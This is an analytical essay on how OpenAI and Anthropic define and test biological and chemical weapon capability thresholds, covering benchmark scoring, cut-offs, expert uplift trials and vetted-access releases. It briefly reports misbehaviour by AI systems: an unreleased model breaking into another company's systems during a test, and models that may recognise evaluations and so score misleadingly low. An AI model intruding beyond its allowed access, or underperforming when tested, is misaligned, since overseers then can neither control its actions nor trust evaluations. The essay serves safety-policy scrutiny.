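OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities of a model call for safeguards. The company first published it in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two levels for biological and chemical capability:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field | An expert, or nobody, if the model works alone |
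| To do what | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement |
| Compared with | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No stated baseline |
| What OpenAI must have in place | Adequate safeguards before release | Adequate safeguards during development as well |

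For High, the model's help must be "meaningful", and the framework attaches no number to that word.

The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI has to compare every new model with a world without chatbots. This keeps risk from building up unnoticed, as it could if each model were compared only with the one before. But a trial can't give its comparison group the internet of 2021. Today's internet offers better tools, so a trial that lets the comparison group use it will probably understate how much a model helps compared with the 2021 baseline, which is what OpenAI has promised to measure.

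OpenAI's framework sets no High or Critical level for radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2023 version covered all four CBRN domains in one category. In 2025 OpenAI moved radiological and nuclear risk to a list of topics it studies without a threshold that would trigger safeguards. Amazon's study reported material uplift only in the radiological domain, which is a reason to question that choice.

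These definitions may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The company said that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Computer security concerns prompted the rewrite. An unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Astra seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the 2025 revision, and the GPT-6.2 system card still uses High and Critical.

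### From a precaution to a finding

In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the High threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that the worry was "novice uplift", and that he didn't think models could yet help anyone create a completely unknown threat.

A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software, as High. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. The *GPT-5 System Card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar decision in May.

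When a developer makes a precautionary decision, it adds safeguards because it can't rule out that a model has the capability, without waiting for a test to show that it does. That makes sense when a laboratory trial takes longer than the time between two model releases. It also means that a model may be rated "High" on a system card even though no test has shown that it has the capability.

OpenAI's wording has since become firmer. In 2026, OpenAI "treated" all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the cheapest. In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model released in June, OpenAI wrote both that the test results "met our threshold" and that it was "treating" the launch as High. In November, OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol meet the High threshold, according to passages thezvi quotes from the GPT-6.2 card. It did not place either model at Critical for biology.

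As of early October, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. A new trial showing that novices succeeded with a model's help would have made the firmer wording easy to accept. The change was in scores on tests that models take alone. Those scores might justify the firmer wording, depending on what the tests measure and where OpenAI sets its cut-offs.

### The four tests

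OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Four of the eight have indicators for High, and these appear to be the first four on the list. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes what each involves:

| Test | What the model has to do | Format |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Correct a glaring error planted in a published laboratory procedure | 108 short-answer questions |
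| TroubleshootingBench | Explain and correct a realistic mistake in an unpublished procedure that a scientist has used | 156 short-answer questions about 52 procedures |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer questions that only people with experience in the field would normally be able to answer | Multiple choice |
| Multi-select virology troubleshooting | Choose every correct statement about a failed virology experiment | SecureBio's virology questions |

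OpenAI wrote the biorisk questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. TroubleshootingBench also uses procedures that are not available online, so outsiders can't repeat either test.

None of the four involves a novice or compares the model with the tools of 2021. To infer from a score that a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI has to assume that a model with expert-level answers would pass that expertise on to a beginner, and that the beginner could then do the work. Active Site's trial found no significant sign of this, though its models already outscored most virologists. All eight tests also concern biology, so they provide little evidence about the chemical half of the category. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI states in the GPT-Rosalind-6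 card that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

### One model with two scores

GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October 2026, is OpenAI's model for biology and drug development. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. The two products differ in which questions they answer and who may use them.

On the biorisk test, where refusals received no credit, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%.

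Refusals could easily explain the whole gap. Astra's refusal rate was 19.8 percentage points higher than GPT-Rosalind-6's, and its score was 15.0 points lower. If Astra had answered those extra questions and got about three quarters right, close to GPT-Rosalind-6's overall score, the two products would have tied, as one would expect from identical weights.

OpenAI adjusts for refusals by counting each one as correct, which raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, past the 80% indicator. The 6.7-point increase is smaller than the refusal rate, presumably because the model refused some questions on only some attempts and still got them right overall. In its own tests, SecureBio leaves refused questions out. If GPT-Rosalind-6 lost 6.7% of the questions by refusing, leaving those out would give a score of 78.3 / 93.3, or about 84%.

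| Treatment of refusals | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Reaches 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 78.3% | No |
| Leave out | about 84% | Yes |
| Count as correct | 85.0% | Yes |

A threshold of "80% on the biorisk test" would therefore be ambiguous for this model. If refusals count as wrong, neither product reaches it, and a developer could lower a score further by training the model to refuse more, without removing any of its knowledge.

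Counting refusals as correct overstates a model's ability when it refuses a lot. Suppose a weaker model refuses 30 questions in 100 and gets 50 of the other 70 right. Its adjusted score is 80%, although it got only 71% of the questions it answered right. A model that refused everything would score 100%. The adjustment works for GPT-Rosalind-6 because that model refused so few questions. A rule that uses this method should either cap the refusal rate or require the developer to test a version that doesn't refuse.

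Refusal rates can also change when a model's knowledge does not. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In SecureBio's pre-release testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, an early version with the outer filters switched off refused 2.1% of the requests in one hazardous task. After SecureBio raised this in an interim version of its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied an updated model that refused all of them. A test result therefore needs a date and a description of the exact version tested.

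A model's score also depends on the number of attempts. OpenAI ran each biorisk question 32 times and scored the most frequent answer. Suppose a model always gives one of two answers to a question, and gives the right one 60% of the time. It would score 60% on such questions with a single attempt, but about 87% if scored on its most frequent answer in 32 attempts (splitting ties evenly). This is a reasonable way to measure a model's knowledge, since a patient user could also ask repeatedly. But if a rule doesn't fix the number of attempts, two testers could put the same model on opposite sides of a cut-off.

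The amount of computation a model uses per answer can also affect its test results. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card includes results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer as the ordinary version. OpenAI expected it to do better on some of the tests for that reason. If a developer tests a model with little computation and then sells it with much more, the tests don't measure the capabilities its customers get.

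### How OpenAI chose the cut-offs

Some of the High indicators are based on human experts' scores. The 31% cut-off for the virology questions is near the 80th percentile of scores from SecureBio's virologists. OpenAI's 2025 system cards describe a similar method for TroubleshootingBench. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as the indicator. With twelve people, that is roughly the third-best score. The 80% indicator for the biorisk test appears to be stricter, because it matches a score that OpenAI had earlier given for experts answering by consensus, and a group can correct its members' mistakes.

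One indicator is met when a model performs as well as a strong individual, and another when it performs as well as a panel. These would be different achievements even if the questions were equally hard.

Testers can collect expert scores in a few weeks, and a model that can't match an expert seems unlikely to replace one. But the High threshold concerns what happens when a novice uses the model. The novices whom Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 27.7% on the virology questions with AI, below OpenAI's 31% cut-off, although o3, one of the models available to them, scored well above the cut-off on its own. A model could therefore exceed the indicator while novices using it still score below the cut-off. It is better for a safety test to err in this direction, but it means that exceeding the indicator doesn't establish uplift.

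An indicator based on novices would depend on how capable a model must be before novices who use it succeed noticeably more often. To find that level, researchers would have to run the same human trial with several models of different ability. OpenAI could then set the cut-off a little below it. Nobody has run such a series of trials, and it would be expensive because one trial costs nearly $2 million.

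Small tests also make cut-offs less precise. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score around 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way from the choice of questions alone. OpenAI can reduce the problem by treating a score just below a cut-off as having reached it, which would fit its precautionary decisions.

### When the indicators disagree

After adjustment for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the cut-offs for three of the four indicators, and OpenAI kept the High classification. The fourth indicator was probably ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, since the model passed the biorisk test and Astra, which has the same weights, had already scored 55.8% on the virology questions, above the cut-off of 31%.

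A miss on either of these tests would be hard to dismiss, because both concern the practical problems that are supposed to stop a novice. But it would offer little reassurance, because these are the two tests with short written answers. The model has to write the explanation itself, and a marker may reject an answer that would have been useful to someone in a laboratory.

A regulator that copied the four tests would need a rule for combining them. As an illustration, suppose each test has an 80% chance of exceeding its cut-off if the model has the dangerous capability and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and that the results are independent:

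| Rule for reaching High | Capable model classified as High | Harmless model classified as High |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 99.8% | 59% |
| At least two | 97% | 18% |
| At least three | 82% | 3% |
| All four | 41% | 0.2% |

GPT-Rosalind-6 would count as High under every rule except the last, which would miss most capable models. Requiring two passes looks like the best compromise in this example, since it rarely misses a capable model and avoids most of the false alarms that come with requiring only one. In practice the results are not independent, because three of the tests are about troubleshooting and a model that is good at one is likely to be good at the others. Four passes are therefore weaker confirmation than four independent results would be.

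The scores could hardly have changed the decision for GPT-Rosalind-6. It has the same weights as Astra, which OpenAI had already classified as High, and it would have made little sense to classify it lower because one score fell short. A written rule would matter most for a new, smaller model that exceeds one or two indicators, because that decision will be harder. OpenAI could treat such a model as High to be safe, as it did with Luna, but competitors under commercial pressure might conclude from the same results that the model is below the threshold.

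Outside tests can also disagree with OpenAI's. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level, while the evaluation company Sequitur Research found large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, suspects models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which would make a low score hard to trust. He had already found the tests for an earlier model "pretty thin". In *GPT 5.5*, he doubted they would detect a new dangerous capability and said he was relying more on the general impression the model had made. He wants every leading developer to run all the tests that any of them uses. That would let outsiders compare models and show whether an odd result came from the model or from one company's test.

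### Tests for the Critical level

OpenAI has begun to prepare for a model that reaches the Critical threshold in biology. According to the GPT-6.2 card, the company is working through four scenarios to decide what threats such a model would pose and which safeguards would be needed. Most of its tests for Critical have no cut-off, and they are newer than the four tests for High.

The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card gives two numbers for tests of biological design, which is closer than troubleshooting to the expert work in the Critical definition. In one test, the model sees five very similar proteins and must pick the one that works. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI proposes 50% as the level for concern. It argues that errors add up over a long project, so a model becomes much more useful only once it is right fairly often at each step.

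The arithmetic supports the argument that failures compound across steps more than it supports a threshold of 50%. At 50% per step, a project with five steps that must all work succeeds about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time. If steps compound in this way, the largest gains in the project's chance of success come when the rate per step is well above 50%. But a team that can repeat failed steps needs a much lower success rate per step, and a model that is right half the time would save it a lot of work. Nobody can tell whether 50% is too high or too low unless OpenAI says how many steps and repetitions it assumes.

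The other test compares the model's DNA designs with those of a simple, freely available program. The cut-off is an 80% win rate, for which the card gives no reason, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored well below it. This comparison is closer to the idea of uplift than a comparison with experts would be, because it measures what the model adds to a tool that anyone can get. But a win rate ignores the size of each win, so a model could pass by winning 80% of the time by margins too small to matter, or fail despite winning 60% of the time by large ones.

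OpenAI calls its 50% a threshold "for biorisk concern" and doesn't say that either cut-off marks the Critical level. The tests that came with GPT-6.2 Astra are more exploratory still. As quoted by Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, they include:

- Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If the answers were simply right or wrong, a score of 70% on 21 questions would have a margin of about 20 points either way, far too wide for a cut-off.
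- EUREKA-Bench, in which the model invents a method for a prediction problem in computational biology. OpenAI grades how well the method works separately from how new it is.
- A simulated laboratory project from Sequitur Research, in which the model plans and carries out several weeks of work on harmless organisms without further instructions.

The Sequitur test is the test most clearly connected to the framework, because a model can reach Critical by completing the whole process without human involvement. OpenAI states that it has no indicative threshold for this test yet. Setting one would be difficult because the simulation assumes a well-equipped, advanced facility, and success in the simulation may not carry over to a real facility, where equipment fails in ways that no simulation includes.

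OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to get dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that doesn't refuse. They worked in a secure setting and concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous. That is a good reason, but outsiders have only two people's conclusion and can't check it.

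The set-up doesn't quite match the definition of Critical either, which concerns help for an expert. The scientists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for ideas. An expert would ask better questions and recognise a promising answer among poor ones. The result is some evidence that the model won't give a beginner a dangerous new idea. To find out what it can do for an expert, the scientists would have to use all their own knowledge, and OpenAI might reasonably not want to run that exercise without government supervision.

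Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at Critical in biology but isn't confident about this. No published score settles the question, so OpenAI's decision rests on the judgement of its own staff and the experts it consults.

### Release to vetted users

OpenAI can still release a model at High to customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approved the plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI safeguards public access through refusals and monitors that can block an answer as the model produces it, but it safeguards its biology models mainly by choosing who can use them.

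OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind to approved business customers in the United States in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. In May, it added a programme for vetted developers of biological defences and US government partners. By September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply.

An applicant must show that it has a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and control over who gets access. OpenAI also checks that a non-government applicant is a genuine business. Approved customers must limit the model to authorised staff, and for GPT-Rosalind-6 a qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. OpenAI monitors use and can withdraw access.

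In return, customers get a model that answers more. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse advanced biology questions, and it refused only 1.8% of the questions in the biorisk test. It also had no automated monitors blocking answers in real time. The model and its successor are still supposed to refuse requests that would help someone make a biological weapon.

There is a good case for this arrangement, because many questions that a monitor would flag are routine for a vaccine laboratory, and a model that refuses three in ten of them is less useful there. SecureBio's BioTIER test, which checks what models refuse, follows the same principle. It sorts its 542 prompts into topics that should be open to everyone, topics that should be open only to verified researchers, and the most dangerous topics, which should stay restricted.

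GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra have the same abilities and the same High classification, but one is for the public and the other is for approved organisations. A capability level therefore can't determine the form of release by itself. A rule that only required safeguards at High would allow either arrangement, or a much weaker one, so it would also need to state what the safeguards must achieve for each group of users. The danger from theft is the same for both products, because a thief who took the weights of either would have the other as well.

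Vetting organisations also suits the High threshold better than it would suit Critical. The High threshold concerns novices, and most novices with bad intentions can't pass as a pharmaceutical company, so vetting excludes many of them. The Critical threshold concerns experts, many of whom work at approved laboratories. If a future model could help one of them develop a new weapon, OpenAI would depend on the laboratory's own controls and on its monitoring to detect this.

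## Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, although its tests had not established whether the model had reached its threshold for CBRN weapons. The tests included an uplift trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic described the safeguards as precautionary because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to develop CBRN weapons.

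Anthropic has since moved further away from basing its decisions on test results. It forms an overall judgement from tests, expert opinion and the state of its safeguards, whereas OpenAI publishes scores that it treats as signs of a High capability. Anthropic's judgement in June 2026 was close. It found that its newest model could significantly help well-resourced attackers but fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, which it had redefined two weeks earlier.

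### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, put the burden of proof on the company. To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. That required:

- an account of the most likely and most serious routes to harm
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
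- a demonstration that testers couldn't get sufficiently useful results even from a version without safety training
- an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests

If Anthropic couldn't show all this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which protect against persistent misuse and against theft of the model by criminals or terrorists. It also had to check that the model was far enough below the next threshold. Anthropic promised to withdraw the model if it could put neither the safeguards nor a temporary substitute in place.

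Under this rule, a company applies safeguards when it is unsure of a model's risk, so it may restrict a harmless model for a long time. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that models might spend a "substantial period" in which nobody could either show that they were close to the threshold or rule out the risk.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed tests

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, required tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or trigger too early, and the most accurate tests change so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one. Anthropic also conceded that nobody yet knew how large the buffer should be.

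On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits to practical failures in its testing. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer.

These are good reasons not to tie a policy to one test for years. But a developer that doesn't commit to a test can decide what a result means after seeing it, which Amazon's fixed criteria were meant to prevent.

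In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by describing a "zone of ambiguity" between models that are clearly safe and models that are clearly dangerous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, evidently Active Site's, but found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

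Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company has a weak case if it isn't sure whether its own model has crossed one. Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite: politicians had become less interested in regulation, and it could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. Both of these reasons would have remained even if the tests had been perfect.

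### What risk reports replaced

Under the old policy, Anthropic wrote a capability report to justify keeping a model under ordinary safeguards, and a safeguards report if it couldn't justify that. Version 3.0 of the policy introduced risk reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Each report sets out what the models can do, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work, then rates the remaining risk in words such as "low" or "very low". When a new model comes out between reports, Anthropic uses the system card to explain what has changed.

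Such a rating accounts for the safeguards, which a capability finding does not. But it is harder to check, because nobody outside Anthropic can say what evidence would have changed a "low" to a "moderate".

The rewritten policy has no general rule requiring Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own, because a company that paused while others continued might leave the least careful developers in the lead.

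Outside review could make up for some of this, but version 3.4 requires it only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and also omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Crossing a weapons threshold wouldn't by itself trigger a review, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing Anthropic, may ask for one. There is some evidence that reviews are useful. METR (2026), which did not cover weapons, examined the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report. Its original review concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of that risk as very low.

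### The two thresholds

Anthropic calls its current weapons thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Both have predecessors in the older policy:

| Version | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | Substantially improve the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states |
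| 3.0, February 2026 | The same help, but with chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage (CB-1) | Significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, with chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 (CB-2) |
| 3.3, May 2026 | No change | Replace the scarce expertise that now holds back novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team can go from design to deployment without a world-leading specialist |

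Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed radiological and nuclear weapons from both thresholds. Anthropic gave no reason in the changelog or its announcement. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025. Anthropic has a filter for nuclear questions, built with a US government agency, but its policy no longer names any radiological or nuclear ability that would require safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds would apply to a model like Amazon's, which seemed to help novices only with radiological plans.

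Another threshold, for automated research, lists weapons development among the fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests only AI research for this threshold, so the threshold doesn't fill the gap.

### A new definition before a new model

Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 applied the new definition of CB-2 to the company's most capable model so far.

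Parts of the new wording are easier to meet than the old. According to footnotes in version 3.4, the potential harm now has to be only comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old wording required harm far beyond it. A model's help is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so help that later models already provide counts towards the threshold. The footnotes also suggest that a "well-resourced team" has millions of dollars and support from recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, and that "a small number" of specialists means hundreds. These details make the threshold more precise than most companies'.

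The requirement for the model's contribution became much harder to meet. The model now has to substitute for a rare specialist through the whole process, from design to deployment, whereas significant help was enough before.

The difference between the old and new wording mattered in June. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to a paraphrase of the old threshold. It also expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and improve their chances of success. Under the old wording, Anthropic could still have argued that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19, or that the help fell short in some other way. That would have been difficult to argue, and Anthropic doesn't try to in the card because it judges the model only against the new wording.

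Anthropic said it changed the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its earlier arguments that models fell short of the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

That may be true, but if every model below the old threshold is also below the new one, the new threshold could still be higher. Critics of the change want to know whether a model could be above the old threshold but below the new one. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule that out, and Mythos 5 may be such a model. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company terms, also notes that Anthropic alone decided that the change was only a clarification.

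The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic had presumably begun testing Mythos 5 before it changed the definition, since the evidence on the model included several exercises with outside experts. It had also amended its policy just before applying it in 2025. Version 2.2, which took effect the month Opus 4 came out, exempted ASL-3 security from having to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic can reply that close cases reveal a badly worded threshold, and that waiting to fix it would mean applying a definition the company no longer believed in. But it could have answered the objection with little extra work by judging Mythos 5 against both wordings and publishing both results.

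### The tests of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with extra filters, and offers Mythos 5, with some of those filters removed, only to vetted partners. Anthropic ran most of its weapons tests on a version that had not been trained to refuse.

For known weapons Anthropic still follows something like its 2025 rule. It treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 by default, because it could not rule this out for earlier models and found no strong evidence that the new one was less capable. The automated tests lent "some support" to this, but didn't decide it. For each test Anthropic had set a level that it would consider notable:

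| Test | Relevant to | Notable level | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Long virology task 2 | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 22.1%, the experts' average | 56% |
| DNA suppliers' checks, lower level of concern | CB-1 | 10 of 10 targets | 2 of 10 |
| Designing genetic sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants, then the best participant | Above the first |
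| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a simple use of an existing program | Above |

The first row shows how a binding cut-off can go wrong. A rule that counted only this score would have cleared Mythos 5 but caught two earlier models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which scored just above the line on the same task, at 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic doesn't think Mythos 5 is any less able. It reasonably attributes the lower score to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards.

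The last row has the opposite problem. Every Anthropic model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 has done better than the existing program, so the notable level no longer separates models that might be near CB-2 from models that plainly aren't. Anthropic paid more attention to how the models handled training data that could mislead them, although it had not set a level for this. Mythos 5 did no worse when given such data, while the other models did.

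The sequence-design test comes closest to a useful numerical indicator for CB-2, because it has a human baseline of 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Mythos 5 scored above the group's 75th percentile on average, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. Anthropic considers the test necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so a high score alone can't show that a model has reached CB-2.

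### The expert exercises

The strongest sign of CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The judges estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

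Anthropic concluded that the model might let generalists stand in for world-leading specialists on at least some tasks. The exercise is consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it. Every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show whether specialists would have outperformed generalists without it. There were also only six teams, and if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the first two places by chance one time in five. The judges estimated the time saving rather than measuring it, though even their low estimate implies work about 20 times as fast.

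In a second exercise, five teams of three people worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

In a third exercise, seven chemists with doctorates used the model, while a comparison group of three more had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no figures. With groups this small, a standard rank-based test could find a significant benefit only if the internet users came out ahead in no more than two of the 21 possible pairings with model users. The card calls the participants non-experts, apparently because they had no expertise in weapons, but they were far more skilled than the novices in most other studies.

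Specialists questioned the model as an attacker might and called it the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. They also found it overconfident and repeatedly made it revise optimistic plans. It made basic errors that would have ruined the work if nobody had caught them.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and showed poor strategic judgement, for instance by carrying out plans in which it had already identified flaws. Anthropic added that AI usually performs worse in real work than in tests and that people need a lot of expertise to get the best from it. Both of these added points are plausible, but the need for expertise matters less here than it would for novices, because the team in the CB-2 definition is well funded and has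 scientists with doctorates.

Anthropic judged the model to be "near the border" of the threshold. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough from the upper threshold, and a model near the border could hardly have met that condition.

### Safeguards without a crossed threshold

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway. It added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biological research. When a filter detects a question about such research in the chat product, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filters cover much more than weapons, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi calls the range of biology questions that trigger them "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic is setting up a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access.

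Anthropic promises that if a model passes CB-2, it will extend ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. The new filters provide much of the extension to ASL-3 protections, so the public version of the model was treated roughly as it would have been if Anthropic had announced that the model had passed CB-2.

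For a model past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could misuse stolen weights, which it expects to require about the fourth level on a RAND security scale. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that a determined, highly capable state could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unprotected model, though it had no sign that such states were making this a priority. Such states are among the actors that CB-2 is about, and filters on the public product would not stop them once they had the weights.

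In July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which it treated as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the card's summary, Anthropic judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5, and "therefore" applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8. That reasoning is incomplete, because Anthropic had thought Mythos 5 risky enough to need extra filters before public release. A model whose risk does not exceed that of Mythos 5 could be just as capable or far less capable, and only the second case would clearly justify using Opus 4.8's protections.

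In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, the next model in the Mythos line, as it had in June: the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report revealed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, most of the period since Opus 4.

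This was a smaller exposure than leaving the public product unfiltered would have been, but it shows that a threshold allowing release with safeguards also needs a check that the safeguards are running. Once Anthropic treats a model as past CB-1, its case for release depends on them. When the first risk report assessed that case in February, the filters were off for contractors and Anthropic hadn't noticed.

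*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report, says that the rating for known weapons got worse in retrospect because of the gap, although none of the ratings that changed rose above "low". It also says that the rating for novel weapons did not rise, but the scale has so few steps that a risk can grow without changing its rating. In June, Anthropic had called the risk from novel weapons low "but higher than for any previous model".

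Anthropic (2026) reported that it had disrupted biological and other misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the misuse cases in that report involved models outside the Fable and Mythos line. Such cases are evidence about users' intent, but they don't show how much more anyone could have done with the model than without it.

### Why "not crossed" is the easier finding

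The June decision prompted an argument against thresholds that describe a finished weapon. CB-2 covers the whole process from design to deployment, but tests can cover only parts of it. A company needs good evidence about every necessary part to find that a model has crossed the threshold, so one missing or doubtful part is enough for a finding of "not crossed". Honest assessors will therefore lean towards that finding, and they can always describe worrying results as suggestive but insufficient.

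Suppose a threshold requires six abilities, and assessors judge each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If a model has all six, they will correctly conclude that it does only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). If a model lacks one, they will wrongly conclude 6% of the time that it has crossed the threshold. Although the assessors are equally accurate about every ability, requiring all six makes them far more likely to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm.

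The June card gives the argument some support. Among the limitations that weighed against CB-2, Anthropic noted that it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. That is a gap in the evidence, not a weakness of the model, and could as easily be a reason for caution.

The bias comes only partly from describing a finished weapon. The threshold Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025 also covered making and deploying a weapon, but it required Anthropic to treat the model as past the threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Restoring that rule for CB-2 would remove much of the bias without any new tests. It would also bring back the problem Anthropic described in February, that a company's thresholds soon stop distinguishing between models if it can't rule out danger for any new one.

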